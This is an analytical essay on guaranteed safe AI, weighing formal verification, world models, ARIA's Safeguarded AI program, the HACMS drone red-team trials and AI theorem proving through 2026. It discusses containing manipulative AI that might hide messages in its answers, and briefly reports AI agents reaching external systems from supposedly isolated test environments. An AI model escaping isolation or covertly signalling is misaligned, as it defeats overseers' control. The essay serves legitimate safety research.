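The fundamental laws of physics may be complete while most of their consequences remain unknown, and verification requires knowing the consequences. Physics therefore gives proponents only limited support. A modeler who knows the Standard Model still has to learn from patients how a drug affects the liver.

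Omohundro's better reply is that a proof does not have to simulate anything. He gives the example of a weight on a spring, which obeys

*m* d²*x*/d*t*² = −*kx*,

where *x* is its distance from rest, *m* its mass and *k* the stiffness of the spring. Its energy is

*E* = ½*mv*² + ½*kx*²,

where *v* is its speed. Differentiating gives d*E*/d*t* = *v*(*m* d²*x*/d*t*² + *kx*) = 0, so the energy never changes. Since ½*kx*² cannot exceed *E*, the weight never moves further than √(2*E*/*k*) from rest. That bound holds forever, and nobody has to calculate where the weight is at any moment. The function *B* did the same job for the rainwater tank.

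The method depends on finding a quantity that stays within limits and also matters for safety. Energy is conserved in a city too, but a riot may use no more energy than a quiet evening, so a limit on energy may not rule one out. Another participant doubted that any such shortcut exists for complex minds built from neural networks. Omohundro agreed that an intelligent system's behavior is hard to predict in detail, and said that developers should constrain the system and prove that it stays within those constraints. This is a good answer for a designed machine, but it helps less with the people and institutions around the machine, because nobody designed them to make their behavior provable.

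### Whether more expert labor would help

Dickson's central argument is about expert labor. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can match a human expert at any task. He observes that human experts have already put something like millions of hours into physics, biological modeling, brain scanning and proof systems, and are still far from the models that GS AI needs. He therefore finds it "not at all obvious" that several orders of magnitude more expert-level AIs would make a dramatic difference. He expects major help only from superintelligence, if at all, and thinks it would come too late because threats such as AI-assisted bioweapons are already close.

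Dickson's inference that labor is not the constraint is weak as it stands. Suppose the past effort was 10 million hours. Ten thousand AI systems working around the clock would match it in six weeks and repeat it more than 80 times in ten years. The earlier work took biology from no simulated cells to one, so it is odd to expect nothing from 80 times as much. Its failure to finish the job is evidence that the job is large. Dickson would still need to show that something other than labor is the constraint.

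He has a candidate in the data. Suppose that a fraction *f* of the time needed to build a model goes into waiting for observations, which AI cannot hurry, and that AI does everything else *s* times faster. The whole project then speeds up by

1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*)/*s*),

which never exceeds 1/*f*, however large *s* becomes. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. If waiting takes a tenth of the time, AI can make the project at most ten times faster. If it takes nine tenths, the limit is about 1.1.

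Dickson does not estimate *f*, which must vary enormously. It is close to zero for a computer program, which anyone can rerun in a second, but high for the effects of a drug over ten years, unless researchers find an early sign that predicts them. AI could also lower *f* by choosing better experiments or getting more out of old data. The argument is strong only where observation is slow, and Dickson does not separate slow observation from fast in the figure of millions of hours.

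"Expert-level" is also a poor description of AI in 2026. The best systems now surpass nearly all human experts at many mathematical problems and can do weeks of programming work on their own, as the rewritten bioinformatics toolkit showed. They are less dependable in open-ended research, where people still set the direction and often have to step in. Dickson expected AI to match experts at everything, then later surpass them at everything. AI has instead developed unevenly, so it could help with modeling before it is superhuman at every task.

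This removes his reason for thinking that help must come too late, but the asymmetry he described between proving and modeling remains, since progress has been fastest where a computer can check the answer at once. A narrower argument also survives. However good AI becomes at reasoning, it cannot deduce facts that the existing data do not contain, so somebody or something has to observe them.

### Hatfield-Dodds and the unpickable lock

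Hatfield-Dodds comes to a similar view from software testing. He maintained Hypothesis, a tool that tests Python programs with randomly generated inputs. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he distinguishes the properties people care about, the specification of a system, the code that implements it, and reality, and says that the gap between each and the next causes substantial difficulty. He objects that GS AI has not solved the safety problem: "you've just moved it around a bit". Developers now have to convince him that the world model matches the world. He would rather they spent the time on threat modeling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking why it would or would not happen.

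He is right about the rainwater tank. Someone who asks where extra water could come from will think of the storm, and perhaps of the neighbor's gutter, without any algebra. A list of worries is less useful for a power grid, because the danger may lie in a combination of ordinary events that nobody would think to list, and a verifier can check all the combinations at once. Moving the problem into the model helps when people know the parts but cannot follow their interactions. It helps little when they have missed a part, though threat modeling has the same weakness because it also depends on what people think of.

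In his biological example, he takes Tegmark and Omohundro to be asking for proof that synthesized DNA is safe for humans. He says this would need "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", since scientists do not know what much of the genetic material in the human body does. Omohundro's list of approved sequences answers the objection only by excluding new sequences. Hatfield-Dodds also asked proponents, as an exercise, to write a world model and a specification for a biology laboratory that would block unsafe outcomes without blocking the work of the biologist Kevin Esvelt.

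*Provably Safe AI*, a 2024 document by Goldhaber and Omohundro that shares its title with Tegmark's talk, lists fourteen projects that would advance the agenda. One is a mechanical lock that provably cannot be picked. Hatfield-Dodds called it "a beautifully compact crux" and offered to bet against it. A co-author of the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues accepted, staking $1,000 against Hatfield-Dodds's $10,000.

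Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 if nobody has produced a formally verified design, if the proof does not rule out mechanical picking, or if nobody has built at least three consistent copies. The design must also allow at least a thousand different keys. If the lock exists by then, experts get the design in advance and have until the end of 2027 to pick it. His opponent wins if they make credible attempts and fail. If nobody makes a credible attempt, or if it is unclear whether anyone manufactured the lock, each side gives half its stake to charity.

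As of early October 2026, the first deadline had not passed, and no one appears to have announced a verified lock. The opponent has already written that his probability of winning has fallen below 10 percent, but he has not conceded. At these stakes, he breaks even with a one in eleven chance of winning, or about 9 percent.

His reason, which matters more than the number, was that he had expected at least one relevant project to start within six months and none did. If Hatfield-Dodds wins because nobody tried, the result will be evidence about funding and interest, but will hardly test whether people know enough about locks. It would still count against optimism about timing. In July 2024, Goldhaber and Omohundro reported that many researchers expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD in about two years. That forecast has held up well, but easier proof has not yet led to even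 this small physical project.

A lock is also nearly a closed domain, but the bet's terms still left questions open. Commenters asked whether a "pick" would include a key-shaped device with pressure sensors and cuts that adjust electronically, or a robot arm that takes the master key out of somebody's pocket. Hatfield-Dodds and his opponent left such questions to an arbiter, but anyone writing a proof would have to settle them in advance.

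### What Young's theorem proves

In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Young (2025) tries to formalize as a theorem the intuition that any description of the world leaves something out. The paper is a three-page summary of doctoral work in progress and states its results without full proofs. It concerns the safety specification more than the world model.

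Young represents the truth about whether something is harmful as a random variable *O*, and the AI's specification as another, *I*. The entropy *H*(*O*) measures in bits how uncertain *O* is, and the mutual information *I*(*O*; *I*) measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. The claim is that for any external concept with some ambiguity, where *H*(*O*) > 0,

*I*(*O*; *I*) < *H*(*O*),

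whatever the learning algorithm and however much data it has. No specification of harm would then be complete.

By definition, *I*(*O*; *I*) = *H*(*O*) − *H*(*O* | *I*), where the last term is the uncertainty about *O* that remains once the specification *I* is known. *I*(*O*; *I*) therefore equals *H*(*O*) whenever no uncertainty remains. For example, if *O* is the toss of a fair coin and *I* is an accurate record of the toss, both quantities are one bit. Young derives the strict inequality, *I*(*O*; *I*) < *H*(*O*), from the "externality" of *O* and the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing data cannot add information about its source. But the data processing inequality gives only "less than or equal to". The strict inequality follows only if externality means that some uncertainty always remains, which is very close to assuming the conclusion.

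Suppose that a drug harms exactly the one patient in ten who is allergic to it. Then *H*(*O*), the uncertainty about harm, is about 0.47 bits. A rule based only on the dose removes none of this uncertainty, but adding an accurate allergy test removes all of it. The main question is whether similar measurements could do the same for harm in general, which the theorem does not settle.

A specification can also be incomplete and still safe. A doctor who never gives the drug to untested patients won't cause an allergic reaction in any of them, even though the rule doesn't identify which ones are allergic. But most of them will go without a drug they could have taken. The later discussion of cautious bounds covers how often such caution leaves anything useful to do.

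Young also shows that a simplified form of "semantic self-verification", in which an AI checks whether it has interpreted a statement consistently, is NP-complete. This means roughly that no known method solves every case quickly. The result applies to the worst case, and it isn't an objection to certificates, because a solution to an NP-complete problem can still be checked quickly.

### Kinds of missing knowledge

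The skeptics' examples involve different sorts of ignorance, and AI can do more about some than about others.

Some of the laws that a world model would need are unknown. Nobody can predict in general what a new viral genome will do to a human body, and scientists often don't know the rules at the scale of cells and organs even where they know the fundamental physics. AI can suggest theories, fit them to existing data and find approximations that run on real computers. Much of this work depends on intelligence, so AI should help a good deal, but choosing between the theories will still require experiments.

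Intelligence helps less when the missing knowledge is a measurement. Even with a perfect theory of rainfall, someone would need to install a sensor to know how much water is in the tank this morning. Similarly, someone would need to open the case to check whether the machine a buyer receives matches the one in the proof. AI can take over slow steps in measurement, such as correcting brain scans. It can also work out which few measurements a safety claim depends on, which may save more work. Measurement also requires access, and Dickson doubts that AI companies would agree to the inspections his argument calls for.

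Unlisted causes make a domain open. One commenter on Dickson's essay imagined a program that sends a series of ordinary requests to a database server on the internet and triggers an undiscovered bug. To prove that the program is harmless, the verifier would need a model of every system the program might reach. This is hard even in software, where a researcher can copy the environment exactly. An AI that has read widely could suggest many more candidate causes than a team of engineers, and every one it finds improves the model, but neither the AI nor the engineers can show that the list is complete.

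Human choice adds a further problem, because people react to the system and to the guarantee. Dickson points out that a chatbot's developers could not tell whose mind to model. A genuine photograph can mislead when someone posts it out of context. More data and better AI should improve predictions of what people do on average, but a guarantee also has to cover the person who does something unusual. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone would produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology. A model that allowed people to do anything at all would be sound, but the resulting guarantee might be vacuous.

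Adversaries make omissions more dangerous because they look for whatever the model leaves out. An omitted cause may be so rare in ordinary use that it never matters, but an attacker who finds it can trigger it at will. Omohundro gives the example of Rowhammer, an attack in which a program reads computer memory in a pattern that disturbs neighboring rows and flips bits there. Engineers verify chips as digital circuits, so their proofs don't cover these electrical effects. He also says that standard models of steel beams fail if someone has tampered with the beams' manufacture.

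His remedy is to model the deeper physics as well, and to state which class of attackers the proof covers. Stating that class is hard. A commenter on Goldhaber and Omohundro's project list, who had worked on provable security in cryptography, recalled that researchers in that field took decades to define concepts that seemed much simpler. AI could speed this up by attacking proposed designs, since each attack it finds reveals an omission that the modeler can repair. But an attacker with the same AI can run the same search, and needs only one omission that the defender has not yet found.

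## The case for keeping to domains that can be bounded

Some proponents accept much of what skeptics say about open domains and propose staying out of them. They would use guaranteed AI only where people already know enough to write the model, or where engineers can build the surroundings to make the model easy to write. For example, a train's surroundings are far simpler to describe than a car's because railway companies laid tracks and put up fences. Ammann calls her version of this approach "strategic narrowness".

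### Ammann's limits

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* limits the approach to well-understood domains that chaos does not dominate. Chaos matters because it makes small errors grow exponentially. If an error in measuring the weather doubles every day, measuring it a thousand times more accurately extends the useful forecast by only ten days, so even a correct model gives little information about a particular day next month.

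She also thinks the approach is poorly suited to problems that depend on what individual people do, unless averages can reliably stand in for the individuals. Suppose a million homes each draw 1 kilowatt on average, with a standard deviation of 1 kilowatt. If *n* homes behave independently, the standard deviation of their total grows only as √*n*, so the total is 1,000 megawatts, give or take about 1 megawatt. A grid operator can plan for that without knowing about any particular household. But if 100,000 people switch on a 2-kilowatt kettle at half-time in a football match, demand jumps by 200 megawatts, because they are no longer acting independently. She excludes chatbots too, because language is so open that formally specifying safe conversation seems intractable to her.

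Ammann also limits the AI systems she considers. She has in mind systems that could help someone cause large-scale harm, copy themselves onto other computers or manipulate the people who talk to them. She excludes any that could discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. Such a system could act through effects that no world model includes.

To stop a manipulative AI from hiding messages in its work, Ammann would ask for a proof that each answer is correct and that no other answer is. The AI could then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. With 1,000 acceptable answers, its choice could carry about 10 bits (log₂ 1000 ≈ 10). Where requiring uniqueness is too strict, she would accept an upper limit on the information in the choice.

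These limits exclude a great deal, but she expects many narrow applications to cover a broad range together. Each application would have its own model, and only the method of producing the models would be general. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked for an estimate of how much economically valuable work allows proofs of soundness and uniqueness. The question is fair because most planning tasks have many acceptable answers.

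Separate guarantees also don't automatically combine into a larger one. Suppose one verified AI runs a power grid on the assumption that demand never rises by more than 100 megawatts in a minute, and another runs a haulage company's electric trucks. If the second AI starts charging 2,000 trucks at 100 kilowatts each as soon as the price of electricity falls, demand jumps by 200 megawatts. The grid's guarantee no longer holds, although both proofs are correct. Engineers can prevent this with assume-guarantee reasoning, which checks that each component's guarantees imply the others' assumptions. But somebody has to know that the trucks can affect the grid, and there are more such connections to find as the number of narrow applications grows.

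### Designing systems for proof

Omohundro wants engineers to build systems with proof in mind from the start. He argues that nobody needs to verify every program, and that developers can write the ones they need in a form that makes proof easy. This is his answer to people who sometimes object to verification by citing the halting problem, Alan Turing's result that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Similarly, if nobody can tell whether a physical system is safe, he would keep people away from it until its maker demonstrates that it is.

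His scheme for DNA synthesizers, in which the machine makes only sequences on an approved list, applies this idea. Let *L* be the list. The property to prove is that for every request and every internal state of the machine,

if the machine makes the sequence *s*, then *s* ∈ *L*.

To prove this, engineers need a model in which the software compares each request with the list, the hardware makes only what the software orders, and nobody can change the list without approval from the human board that decides its contents. People design all of these. Synthesis occasionally adds a wrong letter, so the model would still need some chemistry, and the property would have to allow for near misses.

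The board would need biological knowledge to draw up the list. There are about 10³⁰ possible DNA sequences of 50 letters, so the board could approve only those that somebody had a reason to propose and evidence to support. It would also have to consider what customers do with the products. Ten thousand approved fragments can form 100 million ordered pairs, and a customer with ordinary laboratory equipment might join two harmless fragments into something harmful. Ammann allows for this in her own sketch of biological defenses, which would analyze any sequence that someone could produce by manipulation in the laboratory.

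The allowlist therefore replaces an open question about all possible sequences with a closed question, whether the machine makes only listed sequences, and a smaller open question, which sequences belong on the list. This is useful because a stolen or misused synthesizer would still refuse unlisted orders.

### ARIA's change of direction

ARIA's Safeguarded AI program, with a budget of £59 million, is the main practical test of the middle view. In its first thesis, in 2024, davidad aimed for a demonstration in at least one narrow domain. His examples were balancing electricity grids, managing supply chains, planning clinical trials and allocating mobile-phone channels. The AI would have to improve on existing operations in both performance and robustness, in a use potentially worth billions of pounds. A "gatekeeper" would let it act only within agreed safety limits. One sample specification,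 slightly simplified, was

P(someone is harmed who would not have been harmed if the AI had done nothing) < 10⁻⁴.

Checking this requires a model of what the AI causes and also of what would have happened without it.

Davidad hoped that such demonstrations would eventually change how countries and companies behave. He argued that the leading players would have reason to agree to wait if gatekeepers could deliver more than 5 percent of the value of unconstrained AI and make it safe to release superhuman agents within 15 years.

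The program had three parts: tools for writing and checking models, machine learning to produce AI systems that could pass the checks, and applications. In its call for application teams, ARIA (2024) offered £5.4 million to ten teams and planned a second phase of £8.4 million. ARIA intended to give £18 million for the machine learning to a single nonprofit, which would have worked from early 2026 to the end of 2027.

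ARIA canceled the machine-learning part of the program before choosing anyone to do it. Davidad explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he had expected. He now thought that ordinary AI development would soon produce many of the abilities the program needed, and that ARIA would probably have rejected every applicant. ARIA redirected the £18 million to the tools.

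ARIA then dropped the second phase of applications, a planned call for cyber-physical projects, which combine software with physical processes. It let the first-phase projects continue and made cybersecurity the main focus. It had hoped that developers might not make the most dangerous dual-use AI openly available, but concluded that this hope was wrong. Ammann gives a further reason in her May 2026 thesis. International agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the program would try to make society more resilient instead.

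Davidad's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once sent signals over dedicated wires and now often send them over the internet. The firewall was meant to isolate these systems as the dedicated wires had, which would make their surroundings simple enough to model again.

The first application projects have produced little evidence so far about guarantees in physical domains. In the project ARIA describes most fully, on pharmaceutical supply chains, the team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply-chain processes and identified promising uses. It is now working with industrial partners to build and test products. This work is useful preparation, but it does not show that an AI controller kept a real supply chain within a proven bound. ARIA does not appear to have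 published comparable results for energy or clinical trials.

The cybersecurity work is also at an early stage. A call for proposals that closed on 1 July 2026 had one track for teams that build and verify critical software and another for a team that attacks it. ARIA had not yet named the winners when it opened a rolling call, under which builders will work in eight-week cycles and a central partner will attack each verified system.

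ARIA's stated reasons for narrowing the program are mostly about urgency. Davidad wanted results sooner because he expected AI to change society sooner. Nobody at ARIA has reported that a model of a grid or a clinical trial failed. The second phase was cancelled before it began, so its cancellation is not evidence that such models are impossible.

Urgency explains why ARIA moved, but tractability also influenced what it chose instead. Davidad argued for information technology partly because feedback arrives much faster there, and Ammann cites "unusually strong potential" for progress in cybersecurity as well as urgent need. Software is the domain where a verifier needs the least knowledge of the outside world and can test its assumptions most quickly.

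The program's treatment of scientific models is harder to explain by urgency. In 2024, davidad listed epidemics alongside power grids as systems for which experts would write models and safety specifications. He wanted the audited models to serve as "ground truth" about what could happen. In 2026, Ammann suggested checking models in such open domains for consistency instead of correctness, because the evidence is mixed and the causes are uncertain. A shorter deadline would be a reason to postpone these domains, whereas lowering the standard of proof in them is a concession to the knowledge view.

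### What HACMS proved

The best evidence that bounding the domain can work for physical machines comes from High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a program of the US military research agency DARPA. Kathleen Fisher, who led it, is now ARIA's chief executive. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how researchers rebuilt the software of several vehicles, including a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter big enough to carry two pilots.

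A professional red team first spent six weeks with the original vehicles, their documents and their source code, and found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. The team could connect to the quadcopter in flight, make it ignore its operator, crash the operator's computer and fly the quadcopter themselves.

The researchers then replaced most of the quadcopter's software with about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code. They proved that the new software was memory-safe, which rules out a large class of attacks that corrupt a program's memory. They also proved that the quadcopter would discard every message that was malformed or lacked the right credentials, and that every valid message reaching it would eventually take effect. The red team again had six weeks, the source code and the design documents, and this time could not break in.

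In the next, harder test, the researchers put the verified software and an ordinary Linux system on the same computer, with the seL4 kernel keeping them apart. They gave the red team full administrator access to the Linux side, as if an attack had already succeeded there. The attackers destroyed the camera software while the quadcopter was flying but could not get out of their partition or disturb the flight. They could not take over the helicopter either, and its safety pilot noticed no difference in how it handled.

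In the last phase, the team added a verified geofence, which overrides other software to keep a vehicle inside a permitted area. Malware loaded by a maintenance worker or hidden in a new camera could not make the helicopter leave its zone. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo*, hackers at the DEF CON security conference also failed to break into the quadcopter. DARPA (2025) reports that the tools are now public and that parts of the US government and of the defense and commercial industries have adopted them.

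HACMS supports the middle view because nobody had to predict what the attackers would do. The seL4 proof holds whatever program the Linux side runs, and the architecture limits what that program can reach. The researchers also left much of the software unverified and protected the vehicle from it. Omohundro recommends this approach, and skilled people tried hard to defeat it.

But the guarantees covered much less than safe flight. The researchers assumed that the hardware was correct and excluded attacks that required physical access to the quadcopter. Jamming could still block messages, and a gust of wind or a broken rotor could bring down the helicopter without contradicting any of the security proofs. HACMS therefore shows that engineers can bound the software inside a physical machine, which is easier than bounding the machine's surroundings.

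### How closed systems leak

Even inside a computer, failures tend to occur in parts of a system that the proof does not cover. CompCert is a C compiler whose developers proved that the machine code it produces behaves like the source code. As Fisher and colleagues recount, the computer scientist John Regehr tested C compilers with randomly generated programs and reported 325 bugs. The ones in CompCert were in a part that its developers had not verified and in their model of the hardware. In about six processor-years of testing, CompCert's middle stages showed none of the kind of bugs found there in every other compiler tested.

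Hardware can also break the isolation between verified programs. A proof that one program cannot learn another's secret typically shows that, for any two secrets *a* and *b*, the first program observes the same thing:

out(*a*) = out(*b*).

The result depends on which observations the model includes. Processors keep recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache. Reading from the cache takes tens of processor cycles or fewer, while reading from main memory can take hundreds. A spying program can therefore time its own reads to work out which parts of the cache another program has used, and so infer something about the secret. If the model leaves out time, the equation is true even though timing leaks information about the secret.

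To save time, a processor guesses which instructions come next and runs them early. If the guess is wrong, it discards the results but leaves traces in the cache. Spectre, a family of attacks that researchers disclosed in 2018, exploits these traces by timing memory accesses. The proofs about seL4 do not cover timing, so they do not rule out such attacks. Rowhammer breaks the more basic assumption that memory keeps what a program stores in it.

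A verifier could add timing and electrical effects to the model, but that would require detailed knowledge of how the processor behaves, and manufacturers do not publish all of it. Missing knowledge is therefore a problem in closed domains too, though a smaller one. Engineers can at least repair a closed system once they find the omission, but they cannot redesign a population or an ecosystem in the same way. CompCert's developers, for example, fixed and verified its unverified part after bugs were found there.

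Someone also has to check that the isolation holds. In 2026, AI agents reached external systems from several test environments that their developers had believed were isolated.

### Whether closed domains matter enough

In a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates of GS AI discuss "well-understood closed domains" when they argue that the approach is feasible, but the need for rigorous guarantees on current or near-future AI when they argue that it is important. He acknowledges that these are often different advocates.

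The complaint is a fair criticism of the movement as a whole. Tegmark and Omohundro present provable safety as the only path that guarantees safe, controlled AGI. In his talk, Tegmark argues for it by describing a superintelligent adversary that might hack nuclear codes or design a pandemic. A verified supply chain would not stop a designed pandemic. Much of the evidence that provable safety is feasible also comes from software.

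Ammann's position is more consistent because she argues that GS AI is important in the same kind of domain where she argues it is feasible. She expects verified hardware, software, power grids and water systems to reduce the damage that rogue people or rogue AI could do, even if nobody ever models society, though she does not claim that GS AI would solve every problem of AI risk. HACMS makes such a reduction plausible for attacks that exploit software bugs. Her further hope, that verified software might free defenders from having to keep up with attackers at all, is too strong, because attackers can turn to hardware, stolen credentials or the people who run the system.

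Her treatment of people is the most awkward part of her answer. She wants GS AI to handle AI systems that may be able to exploit human psychology, yet she excludes problems that depend on individual people's choices. She would contain such an AI so that people receive only verified answers from it. This can protect people from an AI whose developer agrees to contain it. But ARIA changed course partly because it no longer expected timely agreement on gatekeepers, and other developers may release similar systems without a gatekeeper. Verified infrastructure would still protect a water company's pumps from some attacks by those systems, but it would not stop the systems from persuading an employee to open a valve.

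## How far AI has automated proof and formalization

Proponents and skeptics of guaranteed safe AI agree that AI will get good at proving theorems. This has largely happened in mathematics since 2024, and software is following. Skill at proof is not enough to support the labor view, because someone also has to write the world model that a proof is about. Whether progress in proof will carry over to writing world models depends partly on how AI systems learned to prove theorems.

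### Learning from the kernel's verdict

Most systems that write proofs in Lean learn by trial and error. A model proposes a proof, Lean's kernel accepts or rejects it, and training makes the model more likely to produce proofs like the accepted ones. This is reinforcement learning, which has also been used to train programs to play chess and Go. It needs an enormous supply of problems, but people have written few theorems in formal languages.

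Szegedy (2020), in *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence*, proposed getting around the shortage with an AI that learns to translate ordinary mathematical writing into a machine-verifiable form, with as little human help as possible. His slides for *A Promising Path To Autoformalization and General AI* (2020) describe a system combining a proof assistant, a reasoning agent, a language model, a library of formal mathematics and a much larger body of ordinary text. Translation would give the agent new problems, and the agent's proofs would enlarge the formal library. Silicon Reckoner's *What is "human-level mathematical reasoning"?* reports his prediction that this could lead to a human-level reasoning engine within a decade, and questions which humans "human-level" refers to.

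Translation was the weak part at first. In 2022, Wu, Jiang and colleagues reported in *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* that language models perfectly translated 25.3 percent of a set of competition problems, a result they considered surprisingly good.

AlphaProof, a system from Google DeepMind, put much of Szegedy's plan into practice. DeepMind described it in *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) and published the full method in *Nature* in November 2025. The training loop has four steps:

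1. A "formalizer" network, which is a version of the language model Gemini, translates a problem from ordinary language into a Lean statement. DeepMind started from about a million informal problems. Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Lectures on AI for Mathematics*, put the number of formal problems at 80 million, or about 80 for each informal one.
2. A "solver" network looks for a proof. As *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, it sees the facts proved so far and the current goal, and chooses a tactic, which is a command such as "use induction" that breaks the goal into simpler ones.
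3. Lean checks the result. The reward is 1 if the proof is correct and 0 if it is not.
4. Training strengthens the choices that led to a correct proof, and the solver goes on to harder problems.

The solver tries to disprove each statement as well as prove it, so a bad translation can still be useful for training. Suppose the formalizer drops the word "even" from the conjecture that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. The solver can find a counterexample, such as 11, prove that it works and earn its reward. Training needs a great many formal problems, but they hardly need to keep the meaning of their sources. The same kind of mistake matters a great deal in a world model, because the model would then misdescribe the world it is meant to represent.

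At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for the best school-age mathematicians, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five of the 609 contestants solved. Another system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, and together they scored 28 out of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. But people had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took up to three days, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours. AlphaProof also kept training during the contest, generating variations of a problem and learning from them until it could solve the original.

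Later systems changed the details of the loop. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes two examples. Kimina-Prover alternates between ordinary reasoning and fragments of Lean, while ProofNet++ returns the checker's error messages to the model so that it can correct itself. In all these systems, the signal comes from a program that checks proofs.

### From competition problems to open questions

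On miniF2F, a standard set of formalized competition problems, the best systems proved about 50 percent in mid-2024. By August 2025, Seed-Prover had reached 99.6 percent, according to *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025). Seed-Prover also proved more than half of PutnamBench, a set of university-level competition problems, and with a companion system for geometry it solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO. These tests no longer distinguish the best systems. Checking each proof took little computation, but the total was large. Harmonic, a company that builds AI for mathematics, used half a million processors to run Lean for its own work on the IMO.

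By 2026, AI systems were proving new theorems. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) reports that five leading journals had accepted proofs by AxiomProver, a system that takes a problem in ordinary language, translates it into Lean and looks for a proof. In some cases it worked on an open research problem for about 24 hours without help and returned a complete proof that Lean accepted. Human mathematicians then wrote the article explaining it.

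AI has also formalized large bodies of existing mathematics. In a talk for the Topos Institute (2026), the head of a DARPA program on AI for mathematics reported that autoformalization had completed a project on the prime number theorem, which describes how primes become rarer as numbers get larger. He called the progress of 2025 amazing but noted that people had still checked and corrected translations and filled in parts of proofs by hand. Before these tools, he said, formalizing the mathematical literature was too much work even for large teams of volunteers.

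OpenAI then released a series of results from models it had not yet made public. In August 2026, an internal version of GPT-6 Astra solved ten open problems. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes the company's estimate that finding the solutions took about $2,000 of computation at its usual prices. People prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then formalized each argument in Lean. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI takes responsibility for the proofs being correct but credits the mathematical arguments to the AI.

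Some mathematicians found one of these results less original than it first appeared. According to Scientific American, its key step combined ideas from two papers, published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". On the labor view, this limited originality is hardly a flaw. If science already holds the knowledge that a world model needs, a modeler wants an AI that can combine ideas from scattered papers. The result is less reassuring if that knowledge has not been published.

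In September, OpenAI announced a solution to one case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports the company's claim that the model took 88 hours to find the solution and that formalization and verification took another 17. If that is right, formalizing and verifying a major new proof took about a fifth as long as finding it. Previously, mathematicians could expect to spend far longer formalizing a proof than writing the original paper.

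### The 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 AI-generated mathematics manuscripts. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they form 372 families of related results, and OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. If each family answers one problem, the model produced something OpenAI thought worth publishing for about one problem in eleven. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that an average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The claimed results include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which is central to understanding how hard it is to find approximate solutions to certain problems, and an answer to a question about operator algebras that had been open since the 1940s.

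Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 percent of the main results in OpenAI's 722 manuscripts have Lean proofs. OpenAI warned that the others might contain errors, and it withdrew three manuscripts within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) and other outlets reported that one had a sign error that invalidated its central argument, on which the other two relied. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. Lean's kernel would have rejected the step with the wrong sign, so these corrections are a good argument for formalizing the remaining results.

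Outsiders have checked only a small part of the collection. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field, number theory. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), only seven seemed relevant to him and only one had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but expects some errors, possibly serious. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve. An independent advisory group OpenAI consulted about the release has not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

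Many of the manuscripts are also hard to read. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Another mathematician told Infobae's source that a colleague could not understand the paper on one of his favorite problems.

Later that month, OpenAI announced that a model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that the proof is 1,147 pages long and that OpenAI is withholding it until a committee of five physicists is convinced it is correct. The article also says a team compared OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper with its Lean proof and found that they did not match, though the team's leader thinks the Lean code does solve the problem.

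Experts have to check the results that lack Lean proofs, and three hours of computation can produce more than an expert can read in a week. Most of the work of checking a world model would resemble this slower review by experts.

### Programs that come with proofs

Software is closer to world modeling than pure mathematics is, because a program has to do something that its users want. In "vericoding", an AI receives a formal specification and writes both a program and a proof that the program meets it. One task concerns numbers in binary, stored as lists of 0s and 1s. The AI has to write a function *add* and prove that, for any two such lists *a* and *b*,

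value(*add*(*a*, *b*)) = value(*a*) + value(*b*).

Bursuc and colleagues assembled 12,504 specifications in Dafny, Verus and Lean. On most tasks, they gave nine language models up to five attempts, with the checker's error messages after each failure. In Dafny and in Verus, which verifies programs written in Rust, an automatic solver does much of the logic and the author supplies hints, such as facts that stay true each time a loop repeats. In Lean, the author usually has to build the proof step by step.

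| Language | Tasks tested | Best single model | Solved by at least one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 2,334 | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
| Verus | 2,166 | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.3% |
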